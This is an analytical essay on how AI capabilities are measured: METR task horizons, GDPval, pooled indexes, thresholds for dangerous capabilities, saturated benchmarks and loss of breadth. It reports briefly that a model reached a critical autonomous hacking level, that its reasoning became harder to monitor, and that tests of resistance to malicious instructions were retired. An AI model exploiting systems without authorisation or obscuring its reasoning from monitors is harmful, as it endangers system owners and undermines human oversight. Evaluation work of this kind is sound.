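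The original tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much of people's work doesn't. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

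Horizons are much shorter in data from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. One extrapolation put the best 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

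That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a pooled index, not a METR measurement, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Even so, the 70 minutes reported for Astra is about six times OpenAI's internal figure, and METR's research found that models do worse on messier tasks. The internal figures deserve more weight from a manager deciding what to delegate.

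### Paid work

Another approach is to give models a sample of the work that people are paid to do and compare their results with those of professionals. OpenAI introduced one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which include drafting a legal brief and preparing a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

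The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But it published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), so the test provides no measure of Astra's progress.

GDPval has an advantage over most tests of general ability because it selects tasks by an explicit criterion, which is that somebody pays for them. Weighting tasks by wages is still a choice, though, and it excludes unpaid work such as looking after one's own parents. GDPval also leaves out manual work. Its scores depend on how ties are counted as well. A model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40 scores 60% if ties count as successes and 40% if they don't.

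A job also involves more than producing documents. GDPval supplies each task with its background files, while an employee often has to notice that a task exists. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without question and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, but a model that writes excellent business plans could still run a shop badly.

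### Pooled indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each AI model, even though few models have taken every test. It uses a statistical model that assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the known scores. Suppose Model A has taken only an easy test, Model B only a hard one, and Model C both. C's two results show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to compare A with B.

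Scores on different benchmarks can be combined into a single scale because they tend to rise together, the same pattern that underlies the general factor. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, Astra is almost as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the index also has separate versions for each subject, and they rank the models differently. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Adding more software benchmarks to the pool could therefore put Fable 5.1 first overall.

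The pool also depends on which benchmarks researchers have built. There are many for mathematics and programming, because their answers are easy to check, and far fewer for teaching a class or calming an angry customer. "Capabilities index" is a more modest name for the result than "measure of general intelligence", but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

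Some companies' safety policies set thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, regardless of how general the model is. A specialised hacking program could meet such a threshold as easily as a chatbot.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all use of the model with tools, and introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied.

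These thresholds are much better suited to safety decisions than "AGI", because they specify the danger and link it to a response. Someone still has to interpret words such as "many" and "well-protected", and OpenAI both writes the policy and judges whether its own model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The rate of overall progress in capabilities must have doubled, or be about to double, from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from extra computing power or other resources.

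In a filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it has already met it. Her evidence includes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but she had seen only the redacted version, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

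More openness would help, but "twice as fast" would still need a definition. "Overall capabilities progress" has to be progress on some set of tasks, measured on some scale. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete grows from 3 minutes to 30 in one year, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours in the next. Progress was equally fast in both years if we count multiples of human time, because the length grew tenfold each year, but it was much faster in the second year on Fithian's difficulty scale. Anthropic's threshold avoids the word "AGI" but still needs a measure of general progress.

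### When models run out of test

All these measures can also become saturated. Long Phan and colleagues made the questions in Humanity's Last Exam very hard so that the test would last, and in January 2025 they reported a best score of 8% on the full set. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Some of the increase may come from the tools. The remaining room for improvement is also hard to judge, because a few wrong answers in the marking key would put the real ceiling below 100%.

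The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026, so it may not stay useful for long either. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, so researchers who want a continuous record have to run some of the same models on both, as ARC Prize does with its successive tests.

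OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and the hacking test ExploitBench as saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a model twice as good at finding security flaws would get the same score.

Task length has no fixed maximum, but METR can't measure beyond the length of its longest tasks. In early 2026, the margin of error for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated, rather than measured, how long many of them take humans. Adding longer tasks helps, but paying several experts to spend a month on each one is expensive and slow, and new models arrive every few weeks.

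### Could these measures show a loss of breadth?

A model can become more skilled and less general at the same time. Suppose a developer trains a new version heavily on programming and mathematics, and its social judgement gets worse:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 |
| Law | 60 | 60 |
| Translation | 60 | 60 |
| Social judgement | 60 | 30 |
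| **Average** | **60** | **66** |
| **Lowest score** | **60** | **30** |
| **Subjects at 50 or above** | **5** | **4** |

METR's software horizon would rise despite the loss of social judgement, which it doesn't measure. A pooled index would probably rise too, and a threshold for hacking would reflect only the added skill. A paid-work test could reveal the loss if it covered jobs that depend on social judgement and its publisher gave a result for each occupation, but an overall win rate might hide it.

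*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale that would detect it. Each family of tasks, such as reasoning or social interaction, is scored by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, a system must pass the threshold for every family, so success in one can't make up for failure in another. If the threshold were 50, the old version in the table would pass and the new one would fail.

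Chojecki has not applied the scale to real systems, and somebody would still have to choose the families and thresholds. Because the scale takes the worst result, adding a set of tests can lower a score but never raise it. A system could drop a level because researchers had written a harder test, even though it could still do everything it did before. The families and tests would have to stay fixed to compare scores over time.

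Old benchmarks offer an easier safeguard. A saturated test can still show decline, since a fall from 98% to 80% is easy to see, even though it can no longer show improvement. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI retests its models against previously discovered ways of getting round their safeguards. It also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many separate measures and reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor even though most of its other safety results had improved, a change that a single safety score might have hidden. But the company also retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, so it gave up one way of noticing if a later model gets worse.
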